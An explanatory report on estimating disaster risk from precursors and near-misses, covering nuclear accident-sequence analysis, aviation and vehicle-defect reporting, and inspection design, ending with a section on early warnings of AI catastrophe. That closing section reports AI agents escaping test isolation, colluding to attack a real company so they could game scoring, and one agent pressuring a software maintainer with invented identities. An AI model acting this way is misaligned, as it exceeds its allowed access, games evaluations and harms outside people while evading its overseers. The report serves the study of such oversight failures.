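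If the agency counts only accidents, it has a 99% chance of seeing none in the decade and estimating a rate of zero. But on average it will see one near-miss, in which the first backup fails and the second one works. A near-miss has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident, so the agency can count it as 0.01 of an accident. Dividing 0.01 by 1,000 reactor-years gives the correct rate, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

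The actual number of near-misses varies by chance. The agency has a 37% chance of seeing none in the decade, which would again give an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. The cooling faults give a steadier estimate, because there will usually be between 80 and 120 of them. But an analyst who uses the faults has to assume failure rates for both backups, not just the second. Events early in the sequence are more common, but an estimate based on them depends more on the model.

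Routine tests can supply the missing failure rates. If staff at each reactor test a backup pump every month, together they will run 12,000 tests in the decade and see about 120 failures. But the estimate will be too low if pumps fail more often in a real emergency than in a planned test.

### Counting the same danger twice

Each row of the table gives the correct rate by itself. If the agency adds the rate from the faults to the rate from the near-miss, it gets 0.02 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 50,000, which is double the true rate. The weight of 1 in 10,000 on each fault already includes the chance that the first backup fails. Over 100 faults, that chance adds up to one expected failure, which the agency counts again as the near-miss. With three backups instead of two, the same mistake could triple the rate.

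Counting each incident only once, at its most serious, barely reduces the overestimate. The 99 faults in which the first backup worked add up to 0.0099 of an accident and the near-miss adds 0.01, so the total is still almost double what it should be.

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that adding conditional probabilities in this way overestimates the accident rate. A paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared the simple sum with three other methods on American data from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true rate, so the comparison could show only how far the methods disagreed.

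*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) covers 4,300 American reactor-years, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor's core partly melted. The other precursors imply about 2.5 such accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island as one full accident adds another 2.3, which nearly doubles the estimate. But a rate of 2.5 per 10,000 implies about 1.1 accidents in 4,300 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island may be the accident to be expected from the other precursors. This agreement is encouraging, but one accident is a weak test of the method.

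Overcounting matters more when an agency compares C with R than when it compares one year with another, provided the error stays about the same size each year. If overcounting doubled C's estimated rate, the agency would move about 2.3 of the ten budget units from R to C, and nearly three more people would die in an average year.

### How the American programme works

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. A committee reviewing an earlier study of reactor risks had already recommended that analysts study precursors as they occurred, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. Reviewers found 169 precursors among about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

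*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the current procedure. Companies that run nuclear plants must by law report events such as the failure of a safety function. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against criteria that include an emergency shutdown with complications, loss of outside power, and failure of a safety system. They can also keep any other event they think could have led to core damage, the kind of accident the programme measures. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

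NRC analysts review the rest and dismiss some after a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions. For the others, an analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The analyst also considers whether the operators could have repaired something in time. A second analyst checks the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

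If the event started a sequence that could have led to an accident, for example by cutting off outside power, the analyst calculates the conditional probability of core damage given that event. If a safeguard was broken but not needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one of the made-up reactors had a broken backup pump for six months. The chance of an accident in that time was 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. With both pumps working, it would have been 1 in 200,000, so nearly all the risk came from the broken pump.

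Faults are much more dangerous when they overlap. If one pump is broken for a week and the other for a different week, together they add about a 1 in 26,000 chance of an accident, compared with 1 in 520 if both are broken in the same week. NRC analysts therefore search the plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for faults that existed at the same time.

An event is a *precursor* in the programme if its calculated probability is at least 1 in a million, an *important* precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a *significant* precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. (The minimum can be higher for an event that shuts down a reactor. It then depends on how dangerous a complete loss of normal cooling would be at that plant.)

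Nuclear plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening left 24 candidates, nine of which proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about an emergency diesel generator that had failed a 24-hour test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The plant had not submitted a report about it. Six of the ten precursors involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their ventilation.

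None of the ten was close to the threshold for a significant precursor. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

### Why a simple count misleads

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

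Suppose the NRC had promised to halve the number of precursors and had done so by preventing 37 of the small ones. The total risk would have dropped by only about 18%. Preventing one of the two large ones would have cut it by roughly a third. Heinrich's accident ratio can similarly lead people to judge risk by the number of incidents.

An agency that ranks plants or hazards by their precursors should therefore add up the probabilities instead of counting events. Twenty precursors of 1 in 100,000 each give a plant a total of 1 in 5,000. A plant with a single precursor of 1 in 500 has ten times that total, although its record looks much cleaner. The agency still can't set its budget from this ranking alone, because under the marginal rule the budget also depends on how much it costs to reduce each risk.

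Small precursors can still help an agency decide what to inspect. From 2022 to 2024, the NRC recorded 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's history. Most were minor risks by themselves. But the generators supply a plant when outside power fails, and the decade's two worst precursors were failures of outside power. Inspections that make the generators more reliable therefore also make a loss of outside power less dangerous. Sattison recommends ranking types of precursor both by how often they occur, to find where plants are weak, and by risk, to find where there is least protection.

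The weighted total has a disadvantage too, because it depends on so few events that changes in it are hard to detect. The NRC found no statistically significant trend in the total risk over the decade, and no significant increase in any group of precursors. It took the lack of an increase as a sign that its oversight remained effective, but this is fairly weak evidence. If the country averages two important precursors a decade, it has a 14% chance of four or more in the next decade even if nothing changes, so analysts could easily dismiss a real doubling as bad luck.

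Targets for the most severe events have the same weakness. In 1999 the NRC aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999). It has identified only four since the start of 1987, in 1991, 1994, 1996 and 2002, so it could have met the target every year even if the danger had doubled.

### Whether reactors have become safer

Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the American rate of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the accident. They put the rate from 1980 onwards at about 1 in 17,000 reactor-years. The accident record alone couldn't have supported an estimate that low. American commercial plants had no core-damage accidents in those 3,440 reactor-years, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,150.

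The method works best when the plants and the calculations stay much the same, but here both changed. The first analysts used generic event trees that covered four kinds of starting fault. By 1994 they had 75 plant-specific models. They also changed how they chose events, and Sattison concludes that it would be inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better models rather than safer reactors, though some is probably real, because the NRC required many changes to plants after 1979. To estimate how much, an agency could run a sample of old events through its current models, although it would need a separate model for equipment that plants have since replaced.

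The risk of a new design is harder to estimate from near-misses. A different type of reactor may use different pumps, or none, and its first few years won't produce many precursors. Precursors from an older design can help only where the new design shares a path to disaster with it.

### Causes that disable several safeguards

The calculation for the made-up reactor assumes that its two backup pumps fail independently, but real pumps may share a power supply, a maintenance team or a design flaw. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) assumes that between 2% and 20% of failures within a safety system have a cause that its components share. If a tenth of the pump failures in the made-up reactor disable both pumps at once, its true accident rate is about 1 in 9,000 reactor-years, eleven times the calculated rate.

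The agency might not notice its mistake, because it would still expect the first backup to fail once in 1,000 reactor-years and would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no accident. But it would give each failure of the first backup too little weight, since the chance of that failure becoming an accident would be about 1 in 9 instead of 1 in 100. Counting near-misses can't correct this unless somebody also investigates why the pump failed and whether the same cause could have disabled the other pump.

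Ayoub and colleagues also included causes that affect several systems across a plant, such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, which analysts typically leave out of their models. These causes are much harder to estimate because they don't belong to any one piece of equipment.

The American programme has missed other paths too. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors from 2000 to 2010. The models did not cover earthquakes at all plants until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. In 2024 most of them still left out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts had to estimate those risks from other documents. The programme's annual reports for 1990 to 1992 identified 84 precursors and listed another 149 potentially significant events that analysts had found impractical to analyse or had too little information about.

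Leaving an event out of the total gives it a weight of zero, which is wrong if analysts omitted it because they didn't understand it. Sattison suggests that the model may be inadequate when a noteworthy event doesn't fit any of its paths. Such events are good candidates for research money, even if nobody can yet calculate how close they came to disaster.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck two neighbouring nuclear plants on the Japanese coast. The cores of three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi. Fukushima Daini also flooded, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators prevented core damage. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near-miss.

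Wheatley and colleagues made a rough estimate from 2,800 reactor-years in Japan, South Korea and India. Without the events at the two plants, they estimated about 1.4 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Those events added another 12.1, making the total nearly ten times as high. The figures are imprecise because they had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities. They also counted the three meltdowns separately. Counting them as one accident would reduce the addition from 12.1 to about 5, still more than three times the estimate from everything else.

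The lower estimate may have been right about how often an accident would happen. At 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 2,800 reactor-years was about 1 in 3. But if reactors fail independently, three meltdowns at one plant within a few days are almost impossible. A tsunami can flood several reactors and their backups at once, so an agency that studied only separate equipment faults would have badly underestimated how much damage one event could do.

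The near-miss at Daini would have been a very valuable warning a year earlier, but it happened on the same day as the disaster. Regulators did have one partial warning in 2007, when an earthquake at another Japanese plant, Kashiwazaki, was stronger than its designers had planned for. It involved shaking rather than a flood, but it gave regulators a reason to ask which natural hazards could exceed the design of other plants, and which safeguards those hazards would disable together.

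### Davis-Besse and faults that nobody has found

In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant had another serious precursor. Cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid had leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. Debris could also have clogged the emergency cooling system, and some of its pumps might not have worked properly. The NRC analysed these faults together and calculated a probability of core damage of about 1 in 170. It has not identified a significant precursor since.

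The method partly passed this test, because it identified the condition as extremely serious even though nobody was hurt and no accident had begun. But analysts could calculate the probability only after somebody had found the damage, so until then the lid added nothing to the plant's total, however badly it had deteriorated.

The plant's earlier record would have helped only a little. Davis-Besse had six significant precursors between 1977 and 1985, but they involved valves, feedwater and electrical power. The NRC might have sent more inspectors because of them, but those events would have given the inspectors no reason to look at the lid. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) names Davis-Besse among the cases in which both experts and laypeople can identify the precursors in hindsight.

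Faults often go undiscovered for years. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 90 precursors from the previous decade that involved faulty equipment or other degraded conditions. In 23 of them the problem had existed for at least ten years, and in nine of those it dated from the plant's construction. The latest year's total therefore leaves out faults that inspectors will discover later.

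Cutting inspections to pay for precursor analysis is risky. Inspection findings supplied the official result for eight of the ten precursors in 2024. With fewer inspectors, the NRC would probably find fewer faults, and the country's reactors would appear to have become safer. An agency should compare the number of precursors with the amount of inspection and testing used to find them.

### Failures that nobody reports

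The programme also depends on reports from plants. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute, because the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. But plants don't typically have to report the failure of one set of equipment if another can do the same job. In the made-up reactor, the plant might never report that one backup pump failed a test while the other worked, so an analyst could miss that both pumps had been out of order in the same week. The NRC partly makes up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to its regional staff.

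Most regulators can't keep an inspector at every site, so their estimates depend much more on whether people who make or see a mistake are willing to report it.

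## How can one agency both punish violations and learn from near-misses?

People are less willing to report a mistake if the agency may punish them for it. Suppose a mechanic at one of the 100 gas tanks discovers that he wired an alarm wrongly a month ago. The fine is £5,000, and inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of finding the mistake without his help. Keeping quiet costs him £500 on average, while reporting himself costs £5,000. If inspectors found 95% of such mistakes, keeping quiet would cost him £4,750 on average, so he would gain little by it. Fines therefore discourage reports most when inspectors are least likely to find the mistake themselves, which is when the agency most needs reports.

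The agency could promise not to fine people who report themselves, but firms might then take less care. Suppose that under the present fines 10 of the 100 tanks have a disabled alarm at any time, and inspectors find one of them. The other nine each add 4.5 expected deaths a year to hazard C. With an amnesty, the number of disabled alarms rises to 12, but staff report half of them. That leaves six, three fewer than under the fines, which prevents about 13.5 expected deaths a year. If the amnesty made firms so careless that more than 18 alarms were disabled, more than nine would remain after staff reported half, and the agency would do better to keep the fines.

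An agency can preserve more deterrence by limiting the amnesty to accidental mistakes. The threat of a fine can deter a manager from switching off an alarm to save money, but it does much less to stop a mechanic from confusing two wires. American aviation has used this kind of amnesty for decades.

### A collector with no power to punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

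The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, decided to pay for a reporting system. It asked NASA to operate the system because it recognised that people would not trust an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. A NASA analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. If the report suggests a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it.

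The FAA does not use reports sent to NASA as grounds for punishment. If it learns of an accidental violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the fine or suspension for anyone who sent NASA a report within ten days. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. Over half of that month's reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 3% came from controllers.

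NASA credits the system with contributing to several important changes, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981 and the technology that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The rule bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. NASA makes these claims in an anniversary newsletter, where it also admits that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

Two drawbacks of this design are that nobody can ask the sender another question once NASA has removed the names, and that NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Many American airlines therefore run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), under agreements with the FAA and often with unions. *Flirting with Disaster* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) suggests that such programmes bring the people who report problems closer to the people who analyse and fix them.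 However, a central system makes it easier to notice that several airlines have the same problem.

### A legal duty that nobody checked

Congress took a different approach to cars after a scandal over Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. The TREAD Act of 2000 led to rules that require manufacturers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage every quarter, along with details of every claim that a vehicle killed or injured someone. Phimister and colleagues give $15 million as the maximum civil penalty for failing to report.

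A penalty for silence should encourage reports, but only if the agency has a fair chance of noticing the silence. Suppose a firm must pay a fine F for a fault whether it reports the fault or not, plus an extra penalty H if it hides the fault and inspectors find it. If q is the chance that they find it, the firm saves money by reporting when

F < q × (F + H)

With a fine of £5,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of discovery, H must exceed £45,000. If the chance of discovery is 9 in 10, about £560 is enough.

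The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) found that NHTSA hardly checked the data manufacturers sent it. The head of NHTSA's defects office said that it relied on the "honor system", and the agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the manufacturer admitted the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to send required data for about ten years after NHTSA first noticed.

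Even the reports NHTSA did receive were hard to use. Manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 broad categories, although an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. When manufacturers asked which category to use, NHTSA's analysts let them choose. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

The American nuclear regulator also makes reporting compulsory, with better results. It keeps inspectors at every plant and gives plants a standard format and very detailed guidelines. Sattison notes that its staff question anything unclear. OSHA, the workplace regulator, can't watch every site so closely, but J. J. Keller Compliance Network explains that it inspects some workplaces that report low injury rates, to see whether their figures are reliable. It also inspects a random sample of those it believes should have reported but didn't.

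NHTSA overlooked information it already had, so better reporting would not have been enough. Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA had data on the defect from 2003. In 2007 GM sent it a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had failed in a fatal crash. Two staff members reviewed the report without noting the link. NHTSA considered an investigation that November and decided against it, without recording why. The employee monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the death toll at 124 or more.

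### Deciding what people should report

An agency that asks for more reports also needs people to read them. When the auditors examined NHTSA, its defects office had eight screeners and received about 330 complaints from the public a day. The office set aside about 90% of them after an initial screening that the auditors did not consider thorough.

The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, has a patient safety system that accepts almost any report from staff, including serious injuries, close calls, lessons and ideas for improvement. A nurse doesn't have to decide whether an event was serious enough to report, so the system is less likely to miss an important one. But Phimister and colleagues warn that the people who run it may face a deluge of reports, many of them about harmless events. The nuclear regulator asks for far less. It received 165 reports from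 plants in 2024, fewer than NASA usually receives in a day. It can therefore analyse each one carefully, and plants keep their own records of smaller problems.

The best reporting threshold depends on how well the agency can sort the reports it receives. Suppose 20 serious near-misses happen each year, and analysts have time to investigate 100 reports. With a high threshold, the agency receives 100 reports, including eight of the serious near-misses, and investigates them all. With a low threshold, it receives 5,000 reports, including 19 of the serious near-misses. If analysts choose 100 at random, they will probably miss all 19. The low threshold does better only if a quick first reading picks out more than eight of them. An agency that lowers its threshold without improving its screening may therefore learn less.

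Statistical tests can help with the sorting, but they produce false alarms too. If an analyst runs 1,000 tests on different cars and components, and flags any result with less than a 5% chance of occurring without a defect, she should expect about 50 flags even if every car is sound. NHTSA had not worked out what results its tests would produce if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real trend from random variation.

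### More danger or more honesty

Reports to ASRS rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991, while accident rates stayed roughly constant. Reports probably rose because more people had heard of the system and come to trust it, since it is very unlikely that flying became ten times as dangerous.

The number of reports is the number of near-misses multiplied by the share that people report. If an industry has 1,000 near-misses and people report 5% of them, the agency receives 50 reports. If near-misses later fall to 800 and people report half of them, it receives 400. An official who judged safety by the number of reports would think the industry had become eight times as dangerous, although near-misses had fallen by a fifth.

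A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body that runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, received fewer reports during 2025. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, listed the foundation's possible explanations, which included safer flying, better training and lower participation. AIN thought lower participation could be the likelier reason because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline encouraging but said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Its *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) was more cautious, concluding that the reports could direct attention to where risk is concentrated but couldn't measure how much it had changed.

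Agencies can avoid this ambiguity when equipment counts the near-misses. Railways automatically record every train that passes a red signal, so a rise in that number means the railway has become less safe.

Aviation has automatic records too, but regulators haven't always used them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026) chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. She writes in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that before the crash, pilots had reported about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and airliners near the airport through their airlines' programmes. An FAA system that detects risky situations from aircraft position data had also recorded about 390 encounters a month in which a helicopter and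 an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Michigan Public (2025) reports that there were 15,214 of these encounters over a little more than three years, and that in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Pilots filed 18 reports a year, and the 85 closest encounters averaged about 26 a year, so pilots may have reported many of the worst ones. But the reports didn't show how often aircraft came fairly close. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let analysts compare airports and track each one over time.

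### When survival looks like safety

An agency can collect good warnings and still become used to them. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. These seals had partly failed on several earlier flights. In 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its heat protection during launch. Debris had struck shuttles on many earlier missions, and NASA's managers knew that this could be serious. But because the shuttles kept coming back, NASA came to see the damage as acceptable.

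The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalization of deviance* for what happens when people see something that shouldn't happen, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually treat it as normal. Phimister and colleagues add that repeated precursors without an accident can make a system seem more robust than it is.

Surviving a near-miss is some evidence that the remaining safeguards work, but it is weaker than it feels. Suppose a seal is damaged on ten flights and all ten return safely. At 95% confidence, the chance that a damaged seal destroys the craft could still be as high as 26%. If the true chance were 1 in 20, all ten flights would return safely 60% of the time. The damage is also evidence that the designers may have misunderstood how the seal behaves.

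Something similar happened in Washington. Controllers there often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airliners. Homendy explains that this had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to work, which made it harder to notice when it was failing.

The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that a near-miss in 2013 led controllers at the airport to seek changes to the airspace. Tower staff also identified a danger area where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter charts. The FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. Its reviewers examined 874 automatic risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision, and classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether the aircraft had followed the rules. An encounter could be legal and still dangerous, so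 a review designed to find violations was a poor way to find this hazard.

### Separate units and protected budgets

At Reagan National the FAA was checking its own traffic, which gave its reviewers a reason to find that nothing was wrong. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore oil, had a similar conflict. Until 2010 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules, so an official who stopped an unsafe well could reduce the revenue the agency collected. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster the government gave these three jobs to separate bodies.

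The split removed one reason to go easy on oil companies, but it could not provide expertise or good procedures. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The absence of another blowout can't show whether the split worked, because even twenty years without one would rule out only rates above about one every seven years.

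The split also did not deal with the conflict between punishing and learning, because the new bureau still did both. For near-misses, it adopted a solution much like aviation's. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power to punish oil companies, collects confidential reports for the new bureau.

Separation can also stop information from reaching people who could use it. Helicopters regularly set off collision warnings in airliners approaching Reagan National, but the helicopter operators were largely unaware of this. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. FAA staff had reviewed the automatic reports without involving the operators, and the airline whose aircraft crashed had no access to the FAA's position data. A separate unit can withhold the name of a pilot who reports a mistake, but it should quickly warn anyone who could reduce the hazard.

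A protected budget is a simpler way to stop routine work from taking over. Suppose the agency in charge of R and C tends to drift towards spending all ten units on R, and a rule reserves four of them for C. If C's true rate is 1 in 200 a year, the rule saves about eight lives a year. If the rate is only 1 in 2,000, the rule leads to about seven more deaths a year. The government should therefore fix the reserve for long enough to withstand pressure from weekly complaints, which means several years, and then review it using new evidence.

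An agency can also change what it counts as work. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, describes a system in which OSHA counted a routine inspection as one unit and a process safety inspection as seven. This reduces but doesn't remove the penalty for slow work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The inspector who spent 40 days studying relief valves gave up 20 routine visits, so she would have earned seven units instead of 20 and still looked less productive than her colleagues.

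### Good performers and low-risk sites

The American nuclear regulator inspects every reactor and adds inspections where performance is weaker. It places reactors in five categories, and those in the worst category have to shut down. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the best category and received only the basic inspections. The other five were in the second category and received one extra inspection each.

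This arrangement keeps the agency from trusting a good record too much, but the categories are of little help in predicting which plant is most likely to have an accident. Nearly all the reactors were in the top category, and two of the five below it were there because their plant had failed to maintain its public address system. A year earlier, 85 of 94 reactors were in the top category. The improvement could be due to better maintenance, less searching for problems, or chance.

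Most agencies can't visit every site regularly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) at one time inspected a firm, on average, about once every 14.5 years. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) studied how environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland handle the many sites they class as low-risk. They argue that regulators can't ignore these sites, because conditions change, small harms accumulate (as when thousands of farms each pollute a river slightly), and the public may not forgive an agency for a disaster at a site it had stopped monitoring.

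They also distinguish two reasons for a low rating. A site's risk is inherently low if it could not do great harm even without controls, while its *net* risk is low if it could do great harm but good management prevents it. A small dry cleaner and a well-run chemical plant might both receive a low score, but only the chemical plant would become very dangerous if a careless manager took over. Nearly every site that could cause hazard C is like the chemical plant. An agency should therefore record what would happen if the controls failed, as well as the overall score.

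Black and Baldwin describe several cheap ways to keep watch:

- Inspectors can visit a random sample of sites, which may also deter violations if the agency publicises the visits.
- They can examine one topic across many firms. When HSE tried this, some inspectors were unsure what to do about dangers outside the chosen topic.
- Other organisations can make the visits. In England and Wales the Environment Agency cut its inspections of some pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years, because private assurance companies already visited them annually and shared their findings.

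There is some evidence for these methods, though the studies measured compliance rather than disasters. In several American states, a programme that combined self-certification with targeted and random inspections improved compliance with environmental rules. Black and Baldwin also cite research in which longer gaps between inspections made little or no difference to how quickly compliance declined.

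Black and Baldwin suggest that regulators adjust their effort to a firm's willingness and ability to comply, as well as to the risk. Their grid assigns low effort to a willing and capable firm even if its risk is low only because of good management that could change. This may be sensible for the kind of site they had in mind, such as a septic tank or a peat bog, but it would be a mistake for a refinery. BP's Texas City refinery looked well run, judging by its injury rates, until the explosion.

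Low-risk sites also need a share of the agency's exploratory visits. *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections* models a split between a statistical sample, which provides data, and sites chosen for their risk.

### Judging a unit whose disaster count is zero

A unit that works only on hazard C will most likely report zero disasters every year, whether or not it does its job. Its managers can count the precursors it resolves, but the unit can meet its targets by choosing easy ones unless managers weight each by severity, as nuclear analysts do. Managers should also ask how long serious problems stay open. In Washington, more than eleven years passed between the 2013 near-miss and the collision.

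Counting completed recommendations has the same weakness. By May 2013, NHTSA had acted on nine of the ten recommendations from a 2011 audit, but it still had not identified the defect in GM's ignition switch. After the 2015 audit, it promised to carry out another 17 within about a year (Morgan, 2015, *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report*). It is easy to check whether the agency Kept that promise, but keeping it wouldn't prove that staff would notice the next defect.

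Managers could test that more directly by slipping ten invented reports of serious faults into the normal flow and counting how many the staff pick out. If staff miss six, the unit has an obvious problem, but even if they catch all ten, they could still be missing up to 26% of such reports, by the same calculation as for the ten flights. Real reports may be vaguer than invented ones, and staff who know about the test will read more carefully than usual.

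Analysts can also replay a past disaster. NTSB investigators simulated the Washington collision with a newer warning system that could issue climb or descend instructions at lower altitudes than present systems. In the simulation, it cut the risk of the aircraft coming dangerously close by more than 90%. But analysts who know how a disaster ended can adjust the system until it gives a warning. Designers had set the existing altitude limit partly to avoid nuisance alerts, so a fair test would also replay thousands of uneventful landings and count the false alarms.

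Outside reviewers have less reason than the unit's own staff to approve of its work, but they often arrive after the disaster and may check only whether staff followed procedures. Requiring reviews isn't enough either. The FAA's own rules called for a yearly review of helicopter routes, but it could not give the NTSB any record that it had reviewed the Washington routes. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also found that the FAA had not acted on concerns from local controllers and helicopter operators. Reviewers would be more useful if they could choose their own cases and the agency had to publish a reply to each finding.

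Managers can ask the unit for forecasts and score them later. A common method, the Brier score, is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. It works badly for the disaster itself. In a year without C, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score and the correct forecast of 1 in 200 gets a slightly worse one. An analyst who always says "never" therefore has an 86% chance of beating a correct colleague over a thirty-year career. If C does happen, her score for that year is 1 and her colleague's is 0.99, so the method barely punishes her even then.

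Forecasts about precursors are much easier to test. Suppose inspectors will visit 100 sites and find disabled alarms at ten. An analyst who gives every site a 10% chance scores 0.09 on average. Another analyst gives ten sites a 50% chance each and the other 90 about 6% each. If inspectors find five of the disabled alarms in each group, she improves the score to about 0.07. She has shown within a year that she can tell more dangerous sites from safer ones, and the agency can use her forecasts to plan its next visits. Her score is weaker evidence that she can forecast disasters that begin in other ways, because she may be good at predicting disabled alarms and still overlook a flaw nobody asked her to forecast.

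## What could give early warning of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI?

Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so regulators can study only precursors, and they must first decide what counts as one. Their concerns include that an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, or that systems could act outside human control on a large scale. Evidence about these dangers can come from incidents in which AI systems misbehave, tests of what the systems can do, and the records developers keep while training and testing them.

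Most of the new evidence in 2026 concerned *agents*, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps without a person approving each action. They run software and often use the internet.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack software. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn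 how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in to help the others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into public software and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and by a narrow margin.

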